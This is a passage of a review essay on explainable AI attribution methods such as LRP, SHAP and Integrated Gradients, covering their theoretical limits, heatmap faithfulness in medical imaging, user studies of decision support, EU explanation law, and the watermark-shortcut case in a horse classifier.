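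The theorem does not formally cover LRP. Completeness requires an explicit baseline, and LRP's is only implicit, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes. In ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 matches Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. But doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its score, so these networks are too restricted to meet the third condition.

The loan example still applies to LRP. With only one input, any rule that satisfies conservation exactly must give that input the whole score. The score is 1 for both models, so conservation hides the direction in which each score changes with the input. LRP-0 does distinguish the models, giving the input a relevance of 1 in A and −1 in B, but only because the bias in B absorbs the remaining 2.

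The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether an attribution could be used to predict whether the score would rise or fall when one feature changed by up to 10 per cent of its range, and whether the score was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The experiments did not include LRP.

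Nearly linear models are an exception. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear and ignores unused features, its attributions equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further condition on the method, the model's curvature limits that remainder, so the attribution does indicate the direction of change when the curvature is small.

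*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. This is inaccurate because SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, and Integrated Gradients does so under mild conditions. The theorem limits what a user can infer from these methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This result concerns differences between equally good models, rather than the behaviour of one model as in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

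### From explained cases to all inputs

An attribution explains a single prediction, so even a thousand attributions may not show how the model behaves on other inputs. In the model f = x1 + max(0, x2 − 5), for example, the second feature has no effect when x2 is below 5, and LRP correctly gives it no relevance. An auditor who explains only such cases might conclude that the model ignores x2, even though it adds 4 to the score at x2 = 9.

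Random sampling helps, but it can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The auditor needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Relying on such a sample also assumes that the heatmap reveals the fault whenever it occurs, and that the inputs in later use resemble the sample.

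Explanations are therefore better at disproving a claim than at proving one. If covering the watermark in a single photograph makes the "horse" score collapse, the classifier doesn't rely only on horses. But however many heatmaps look normal, the classifier may still use a shortcut that none of them happened to include.

Certifying a model requires a statement about every input within defined limits, such as "no change of up to 5 per cent in this feature changes the output by more than 1 per cent". Samek and colleagues suggest that global explanations, such as prototypes, could in principle verify that a model gives high scores only to valid cases. But a search for prototypes may miss some high-scoring inputs, so it can't rule out that an invalid case also scores high.

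Querying the model directly gives more reliable results but takes more computation. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that evaluates the model at random points near an input and reports any change above a threshold. The test requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect the sensitivity described above more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the result applies only to inputs near the one tested.

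The European Union's AI Act, which Haufe and colleagues cite, requires that deployers of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. An explanation may help to meet that requirement without showing that the system is safe or fair. Haufe and colleagues also reviewed assessment frameworks, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union and a German pre-standard on explainability. They found these too abstract to help a developer choose an explanation method for a particular purpose or judge what its results would justify.

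## Are faithful explanations harder to understand?

A heatmap for VGG-16 assigns a relevance value to each of 50,176 pixels. Someone who read one value per second would need 14 hours to read them all. They would still know nothing about the layers between the pixels and the score, and any shorter explanation would leave out even more.

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows the problem on a small scale. At (2, 1), the effects of x1 alone, of x2 alone and of their interaction are 6, 1 and −2. These three numbers determine the score for every combination of present and absent inputs. An attribution has only one number per input, so no attribution method can convey all three effects. With 20 inputs, a full account needs over a million numbers, while an attribution has 20.

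A shorter explanation is therefore usually somewhat less faithful. But adding detail doesn't necessarily make an explanation more faithful, since much of the detail in a heatmap can be noise.

### File size as a measure of complexity

Samek and colleagues estimated how much information a heatmap contains by saving it as a JPEG image and recording the size of the file. Smooth or repetitive pictures compress well, so a simple heatmap produces a small file. The averages, in bytes, were:

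| Network | Occlusion | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698 | 1,828 | 5,795 |
| ResNet-50 | 694 | 2,928 | 5,978 |

They conclude that occlusion is the most "interpretable" of the three because it shows only roughly where the evidence is. Integrated Gradients puts information into every pixel, which they consider overwhelming for a reader.

However, file size is a weak measure of how easy a heatmap is to understand. Occlusion's files are small mostly because of its patch size, which limits each heatmap to 169 different values no matter how complicated the network is. Adding up LRP's relevances over blocks of a similar size would shrink its files too. A blank heatmap would have the smallest file, but it would explain nothing. File size also doesn't account for differences between readers, although Samek and colleagues note that a layperson may want a rough picture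 where an expert wants precise technical terms.

These figures also do not show that faithful heatmaps are more complex. On VGG-16, LRP's files were less than a third the size of those from Integrated Gradients, yet removing pixels in LRP's order eliminated more of the evidence for the class. LRP's files were 60 per cent larger on ResNet-50, where it also did worse at pixel-flipping.

### Heatmaps that look right

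Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can be convincing but unfaithful, and their warning applies to anyone who tries several settings and keeps the clearest heatmap. Samek and colleagues' first practical recommendation is to try different parameters. In their example, a network estimates age from photographs of faces. Using LRP-epsilon in every layer gave a heatmap whose sign changed every few pixels. A composite of rules gave a much clearer heatmap, in which baldness counted as evidence for both "0–2" and "60+".

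The composite was probably the better choice, because using one rule in every layer causes problems. But a user who judges heatmaps only by eye could just as easily switch from a faithful one to an unfaithful one. It is safer to test the candidates for faithfulness first and then pick the most readable of those that pass.

In medicine, researchers often compare heatmaps with regions that doctors have marked. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad did this in 2026 with four vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words. The New Indian Express reports that MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the regions radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, but the two radiologists who looked at the heatmaps rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful than a tight one because a radiologist also needs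 to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends.

A Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), says that the reader study covered 124 cases and that, on typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates. These templates mark where a disease appears on average, regardless of the patient's image. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding in the individual X-ray only on unusual cases. Localisation also got worse when the team removed information about the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and place the heatmap afterwards.

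The overlap and the ratings both measure plausibility, because they compare the heatmap with what doctors expect to see. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) shows how far this can be from what the model does. It measured how much of MedGemma's attention fell inside the boxes that marked the true findings on 637 X-rays. The coverage was 0.037, lower than for boxes shifted to the side (0.042) or placed at random (0.048 and 0.052). This doesn't contradict the radiologists' preference, because the images differed from those in Hyderabad and the heatmaps may have too. But it makes their preference poor evidence that MedGemma was attending to the disease.

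Some models may be able to answer questions about X-rays with little use of the image. In one set of 80 cases from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8 per cent correctly, compared with 81.3 per cent for a human reader. A heatmap over the X-ray can't explain an answer that the model could have given without the image.

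Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays do better, but not as well as radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined. Across 520 findings, the peak was inside the region 57.5 per cent of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for a transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the region 88.8 per cent of the time. The convolutional network located an enlarged heart in 96.4 per cent of cases at one hospital, but a fixed template would probably do well too, because the heart is in much the same place in everyone. When a peak falls outside the region, we also can't tell whether the heatmap or the classifier is at fault.

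The choice of overlap measure can affect which heatmap scores better. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses two measures. The first is the share of all relevance that falls inside the marked region, and the second is only whether the heatmap highlights some relevant part of that region. Suppose a lesion covers 5 per cent of an image, and the heatmap spreads its relevance evenly over a lung that contains the lesion and covers 30 per cent. Only a sixth of the relevance lies on the lesion, so the heatmap scores poorly on the first measure, but it can pass the second.

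The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, defends the looser kind of measure. It argues that a model can attend to the correct region without tracing the lesion's edge, and reports that its own model did so in 90.2 per cent of chest X-rays. The argument is a fair description of how doctors use a heatmap. But a looser measure is easier to satisfy by accident, and a heatmap that highlighted the whole image would always pass.

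### Clearer inputs

An attribution is easier to understand if it uses features the reader knows. Samek and colleagues demonstrate this with AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of digits spoken by 60 people. They trained a network to tell male from female voices using the raw waveform, with 8,000 measurements per recording. LRP showed that the network relied mainly on the outer edge of the waveform, a finding that explains little to a human listener.

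They then converted each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. For male speakers, the relevance now lay on the lowest frequencies of the voice, and for female speakers on the harmonics just above them. This agrees with phonetics research on the two groups. *AudioMNIST* (2018), which introduced the dataset, had reached a similar conclusion.

Average accuracy rose from 91.74 to 95.87 per cent when spectrograms replaced waveforms, and Samek and colleagues present this as a case where more readable inputs did not reduce accuracy. But they also switched to a network designed for images, which suits spectrograms, so the gain may have nothing to do with the inputs. The first network's accuracy also varied between test groups, with a standard deviation of 8.60 percentage points, about twice the gain. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations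 for Audio Event Classification* (2023) cites a comparison of five networks on three sound datasets in which the two that used waveforms, the less readable input, were the most accurate.

The spectrogram heatmaps explain a new network, so they wouldn't show a company how a waveform network it already uses makes its decisions. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) avoids this problem by placing a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of the trained network. The transform turns a waveform into frequencies, and the inverse turns the frequencies back into the same waveform, so the network's outputs don't change. LRP can then continue one step further back and assign relevance to the frequencies.

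This keeps the original network, although the reader still has to choose how to view the relevance. Relevance by frequency doesn't show when in the recording a sound mattered. Relevance by both time and frequency shows this, but it contains more numbers, and its detail depends on the length of the time segments.

When the input is sound, people can also listen to the explanation. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), the AudioMNIST researchers proposed "audible heatmaps" because people may understand an explanation of sound more easily when they hear it.

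### Adding up relevance

A simpler approach adds up relevance over larger units, without changing the network or its inputs. For speech, *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) argues that single audio samples lack context and uses whole words instead. Samek and colleagues suggest dividing a signal into meaningful phases, as doctors do with a heartbeat recording.

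Conservation makes it easy to justify summing relevance over a word or an image region, because the total is then that unit's share of the score. But the sum hides the pattern inside the unit. A region with relevances of 50 and −49 has the same total as a region with 1 and 0, although the first contains strong conflicting evidence and the second almost none. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately preserves this difference and requires one extra number per region.

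Where a recording is divided into segments also affects the explanation. If a network responds to the transition between two words, a word-by-word explanation splits that evidence between them and may make both look weak. Fixed-length segments have a similar problem, and their length can change which part of the recording seems important.

One can also add up relevance over many predictions. For the concrete data, Samek and colleagues reduced the whole dataset to six numbers by sorting the samples into three clusters and the features into two groups, age and composition. In one cluster, composition raised the predicted strength, while most other contributions, especially those of age, lowered it. Six numbers are easy to read, but they can't show which ingredient was responsible or whether two ingredients cancelled each other out.

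### Pairs of features and paths through a graph

Some networks need more detail than a heatmap provides. A network that judges how similar two images are turns each into a list of hidden numbers, φ(x) and φ(x′), and adds up their products. An object in one image matters only if something in the other matches it. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, therefore gives relevance to pairs of features, one from each image:

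R_ii′ = Σ_m R_i(φ_m(x)) · R_i′(φ_m(x′))

R_i(φ_m(x)) is the relevance that LRP assigns to feature i when it explains the m-th hidden number. Suppose two photographs each show a wheel and a window. In network A, one hidden number is 2 because of the wheel and another is 2 because of the window. The similarity is 2·2 + 2·2 = 8, and BiLRP gives 4 to wheel–wheel, 4 to window–window and nothing to the mixed pairs, which match the wheel in one photograph with the window in the other. In network B, the wheel and the window each contribute 1 to a single hidden number. The similarity is 2·2 = 4, and BiLRP gives 1 to each of the four pairs, including the mixed ones.

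An ordinary heatmap would split the similarity evenly between wheel and window for both networks, so it wouldn't show that network B doesn't distinguish between the two objects.

The drawback of these explanations is their size. Two images of 50,176 pixels each form about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Dividing each image into a 7 × 7 grid and adding up the scores for each pair of blocks leaves 2,401 scores, and a reader will look at only the strongest few. In an example from Samek and colleagues, the lines between two photographs of aeroplanes mostly connect the fronts of the planes.

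GNN-LRP explains graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. In every layer, each atom receives information from the atoms it is bonded to, so the network can use the same bond several times. GNN-LRP assigns relevance to paths of connected atoms instead of single atoms. In a molecule of 20 atoms where information can stay put or move to one of three neighbours in each layer, three layers allow 20 · 4³ = 1,280 paths.

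Explanations that include interactions between features come closer to what the network computes, but they are harder to understand. Samek and colleagues warn that interactions also take more data to establish reliably, and that with many input features only the effects of single features may be robust. Calculating exact Shapley values for interactions is infeasible for most deep networks.

### Concepts inside the network

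A heatmap can mark a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to its stripes, shape or colour. Concept-based methods are meant to show which of these mattered by explaining the network's score in terms of its hidden activations.

In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user chooses the concept. For "stripes", the user collects images with stripes and images without, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. This gives a direction v in which activations become more stripe-like. TCAV then calculates how the class score changes in that direction:

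S = ∇_a f(a) · v

If the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1) and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product S is 2·0.6 − 1·0.8 = 0.4, so a small increase in stripes would raise the score. Repeating this over many images of zebras gives the share of images for which S is positive.

The result is short and in plain language, but it measures the score's sensitivity to stripes, not how much of the score they contributed. It also covers only concepts that someone thought to test, so a user who tested the horse classifier for "mane" and "hooves" would miss the watermark. The linear classifier may also find a direction for something that merely tends to accompany stripes, such as grassland if most of the striped images show zebras.

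Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), developed by researchers in the same Berlin group as LRP, starts from the network's own neurons or channels instead:

1. Run LRP from the chosen output down to a hidden layer.
2. Select one channel with high relevance and set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Continue LRP down to the input. The heatmap now shows only the part of the score that went through this channel.
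4. Find the images in a dataset for which this channel was most relevant, and let a person decide what they have in common.

The small network has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2. LRP-0 gives x1 and x2 relevances of (2, 1) through h1 alone and (4, −2) through h2 alone, which add up to the (6, −1) seen earlier. The relevance of −1 for x2 combines support of 1 through h1 with opposition of 2 through h2, which the single heatmap could not show.

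The first three steps lose nothing, because the separate heatmaps add up to the original one. Later steps lose information. If the user sees only the top five of a layer's 512 channels, the explanation should state what share of the relevance those five hold. Naming each concept also takes human judgement, and a channel that responds to both dog ears and leather furniture has no good name.

Fraunhofer HHI's evidence comes from a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. CRP showed the concepts that the network associated with "diseased" and "healthy", and researchers could compare these with brain regions known to be involved in the disease. Agreement would make the explanation more plausible, but a stronger test of faithfulness is to switch off a concept's channel and see whether the score falls as expected from the channel's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues similarly intervened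 on single neurons in Phi-1.5.

The institute's more recent tool, SemanticLens, aims to describe the function and quality of every neuron in a model. Samek compares this with an Airbus A340-600, whose engineers have to document the function and reliability of over four million parts. The comparison makes neural networks seem easier to document than they are, because engineers design each aircraft part for a purpose, while training may spread one function over many neurons or give one neuron several functions.

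Concept explanations are easiest to check when researchers can edit a single concept out of an image and see how the answer changes. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations this way. According to the paper, this requires large sets of expert markings and image-editing models, and chest X-rays are the only kind of medical image that has both. The evaluation also covers only questions that the model answers correctly, because it is unclear what the right explanation of a wrong answer would be, although a doctor may need an explanation most when the model is wrong.

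### Inherently interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation matching the model on every input could replace the model, while any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which. She also disputed that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly for tables of data with meaningful features, such as criminal records or medical histories.

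Her first argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which explain a model by imitating it. It applies less directly to LRP, which summarises a calculation rather than offering a second model. An LRP-0 attribution of (6, −1) correctly describes the gradient times the input in the small network. But it leaves out most of what the network would do with other inputs, and a reader may not realise this.

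Samek and colleagues accept that self-explainable models are useful for many tasks, but argue that they are of limited use for explaining an existing black box. A simple model would have to match the black box closely on every possible input and still have a structure that people can follow.

That is correct for an auditor who has to examine a system already in use, but Rudin's proposal applies earlier, when an organisation can still choose what to build. For a loan or parole decision based on a few dozen features, the organisation can train both kinds of model and compare them. If the interpretable one is about as accurate, a post hoc explanation of the other has little benefit to justify its risks. The case for interpretable models is much weaker for photographs, speech and long texts, whose inputs are thousands of pixels, samples or tokens, because even a linear model would have too many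 terms to read.

A simple form doesn't guarantee understanding either. The blood pressure model from the previous section is just x1 − x2, yet its negative weight on age could still mislead a doctor. Additive models, a popular interpretable type, add up a separate effect for each feature, so they can't represent interactions. The small network scores 5, 6, 1 and 0 on the four combinations of present and absent inputs, and the best additive model is off by 0.5 on each.

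### When the features are the problem

We can also describe the small network's input by the sum s = x1 + x2 and the difference d = x1 − x2. The score is then max(0, s) + 2·max(0, d). At (2, 1), s is 3 and d is 1, so s contributes 3 and d contributes 2. The two features no longer interact, and occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 all give (3, 2). With the original features, they gave three different answers. An additive model in s and d could also represent this function exactly.

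For a signal with two samples, the Fourier transform computes exactly s and d, so switching to them is a small-scale version of going from waveforms to frequencies. The explanation is as short as before but more faithful, because two numbers are now enough to work out the score for every combination. The apparent conflict between faithfulness and understandability came from describing the network in terms of x1 and x2.

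The blood pressure model behaves in the same way. The patient's blood pressure had a relevance of 3 and age had −2. If we replace the two features with one, blood pressure relative to the normal value for the patient's age, that feature receives the whole score of 1. Most doctors would find this easier to interpret. But the single feature no longer shows that a wrongly entered age would change the result, so someone checking data entry would still want the original two.

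Better features help only if the reader understands them and the network's score depends on only a few of them. A user can check the second condition by removing everything except the regions, frequencies or channels listed in the explanation. If the score stays about the same, a short explanation covers most of what produced it. If the score drops sharply, and other choices of units do no better, the network's evidence is probably spread over many interacting parts, and any short explanation will be incomplete.

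## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and easy to read without helping anyone make better decisions. Whether a heatmap improves a doctor's diagnoses depends on the doctor as well as the heatmap, so researchers have to test explanations on people. In most of these experiments, people decide better with an AI system's prediction than on their own, but adding an explanation improves their decisions only slightly more.

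### How researchers measure usefulness

In a typical experiment, some participants decide alone, others see the AI's prediction, and others see the prediction with an explanation. The fairest way to measure the explanation's benefit is to compare the last two groups, because a comparison with people who decided alone also counts the benefit of the prediction.

Researchers can also ask participants to predict what the model will do with new inputs. If someone has learned from heatmaps that a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, they should expect it to label a watermarked photograph of a ship as a horse. This tests whether people understand the model, even when the model is wrong.

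Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and average accuracy can hide it. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them, and an explanation makes all of its advice more convincing:

| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 60% | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Prediction and explanation | 95% | 80% | 76 + 4 = 80 |

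With the explanation, accuracy stays the same, but the person catches only 4 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8. If the AI is later used on unfamiliar cases and is right on only 60 out of 100, a person with the same habits makes 70 correct decisions without the explanation and 65 with it.

A study that includes only correct advice would miss this problem and report an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only correct advice, so its results can't show whether the explanations would also have made people accept wrong advice.

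### Early experiments with heatmaps

By 2021, hundreds of papers had proposed or used attribution methods, but researchers had judged most of the methods only by automatic scores. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran what they describe as the first user study of whether heatmaps help people classify ImageNet photographs and dog breeds. Overall, heatmaps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who worked with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

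The automatic scores also correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. Tests such as pixel-flipping still have value, because they check whether a heatmap shows what the network relied on, while success at naming dog breeds also depends on what the viewer knows. A heatmap may correctly show that the network relied on a dog's ears, but someone who doesn't know how the ears of two breeds differ can't use it to catch a mistake.

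In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much each method helped people understand the AI varied widely between scenarios, so a method's success in one is weak evidence that it will help in another. They concluded that users need other kinds of information as well as better heatmaps.

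*HIVE* (2021), short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, tested whether explanations make people rely too much on a model's predictions. Nearly 1,000 people saw explanations from one of four types of method, including Grad-CAM and two networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training images. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including the wrong ones, and didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which predictions were right.

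*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questions in this study. It argues that people give unreliable answers when rating vague concepts on a fine scale, and that the study hid information that prototype networks use to classify an image, such as how strongly each prototype matched. These objections weaken the results for prototypes more than those for Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM does not use prototypes.

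### What larger comparisons have found since

Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It expresses each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is about 0.9 percentage points.

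| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without the studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The first row covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. Studies at high risk of bias, for example because they didn't report how they assigned participants to groups, had an average effect of 0.28. The results of the better studies are consistent with either no benefit from explanations or a small one.

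The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what small change to the input would have changed the output. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The meta-analysis results are less negative than those of the dog-breed experiment, since explanations don't usually make decisions worse. The meta-analysis also confirms that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. But Haag included only classification tasks and left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so we can't tell from these results whether explanations help people understand a model.

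### Experiments with doctors

Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, because practice can affect the later results. Medical studies often use this design because specialists are hard to recruit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of this kind in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain with the predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain with the heatmaps was not. The surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of either gain.

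*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the most encouraging result. In this study of 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless cases recognised) rose from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. Only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this variation must be chance, but the average gain doesn't establish that explanations help every doctor. The reported effect size of 0.29 can't be compared directly with Haag's, because it appears to be measured against the spread in the doctors' changes in accuracy rather than the spread in their accuracy.

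Some larger gains were reported by studies with weak designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they needed about a quarter less time. But they had already seen every image once, so they might have improved without heatmaps. To separate the two effects, some radiologists would have had to do the second reading without them.

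### Trust and confidence

Many studies ask people how much they trust or like an explanation, which is easier than measuring whether they decide correctly. The systematic review of medical imaging describes a randomised experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than LRP or LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is one of the few direct comparisons of LRP with other methods on users, but the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust and satisfaction don't show that they would have made better decisions. The review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, but these ratings don't show whether it improves diagnosis.

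More trust in an AI is desirable only if the AI is reliable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced their trust in error-prone ones. But even a reliable system can be wrong about a particular patient, and clinicians often couldn't tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong, and explanations occasionally made them more likely to accept its mistakes.

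Explanations can reduce this problem under some conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, clinicians were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

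### Why the results differ

An explanation can improve a decision only if it helps the person recognise when to overrule the AI. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, overruling it is usually a mistake. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers and is right 85 per cent of the time. Someone who overrules it on 10 randomly chosen cases out of 100 turns about 8.5 correct answers into errors and corrects 1.5 errors, so accuracy falls to 78 per cent. This may partly explain why people did worse than the AI alone on dog breeds. In such a task, an explanation that merely persuades people to obey the AI would raise accuracy, but only until the AI became less reliable.

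It also matters whether the person can check the answer. When a language model answers a question about a long document, an attribution to one sentence lets the reader check whether that sentence supports the answer. A heatmap on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look again. It is much less useful if the radiologist can't see anything unusual there, because the heatmap doesn't show whether the model has detected something subtle or made a mistake.

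Expertise has mixed effects because experts are better at checking an explanation but have less to gain from the AI. The scoping review of decision-making in medicine found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than their junior colleagues did. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, earlier research suggests that explanations can support less experienced staff and help with ambiguous cases, but they also take extra effort and can encourage people to confirm what they already believe. Individuals also vary, so Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust, reliance and performance separately for each of ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images.

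Haag suggests that results depend on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore how a system behaves, but it demands extra thought from someone who only has to make a quick classification. The short length of most experiments probably also affects the results. Participants usually get a single session and don't find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little chance to learn which explanations accompany errors. A doctor who used the same system for a year and saw how the patients fared might do better, or might stop looking at the explanations.

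Success also means something different for each audience:

- **Developers** want to find faults in the model. They can look through thousands of explanations, and one that reveals a shortcut is valuable even if the others are useless.
- **Experts**, such as doctors, have to decide about one case at a time, and an explanation has to help them with that case.
- **People affected by a decision** usually don't make it. They need to know whether it rested on wrong data or unfair reasons, and what they could challenge.

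Experiments on accuracy mostly concern the second of these groups. They provide little evidence on whether an applicant refused a loan could use an explanation to contest the refusal, which is the main legal concern.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

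The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

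An explanation under this ruling therefore has to be both faithful and understandable, and attribution methods can fail to be either. For example, a company using one definition of SHAP could tell customers that a piece of personal data had counted against them when the model never used it.

Attributions also don't show how different data would have changed the result, which is the information the Court suggested. In the earlier example of two loan models, an applicant with an income of 1 gets a score of 1 and an attribution of 1 from both. If the lender requires a score of 1.1, the applicant would have needed an income of 1.1 under model A. Under model B, an income of 0.9 would have been enough, because the score falls as income rises in that range.

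Companies often argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that they must then give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs their interests against the customer's. A national law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austria's did.

The GDPR right in this case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. People can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health,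 safety or fundamental rights.

However, people probably can't use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. According to a 2025 working paper from the Council of the European Union, written while the amendment was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, Article 86 is in force but doesn't yet cover any system. The amendment also delays the requirements for high-risk systems, including the requirement that organisations using them be able to interpret their output. Until December 2027, someone a company turns down with the help of AI has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may not help if a person made the final decision.

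## What faults have explanations found in trained models?

Explanations have helped developers most in searching for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

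### The copyright tag

The best-known case involves a horse classifier and a watermark. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with an older type of classifier on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The older method summarises the statistics of small image patches as Fisher vectors and passes them to a linear classifier.

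The network and the Fisher vector model recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60 and 80.45 per cent respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with a horse above those without one. In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

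Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. Removing the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These interventions are convincing because they measure the tag's effect without relying on the heatmap.

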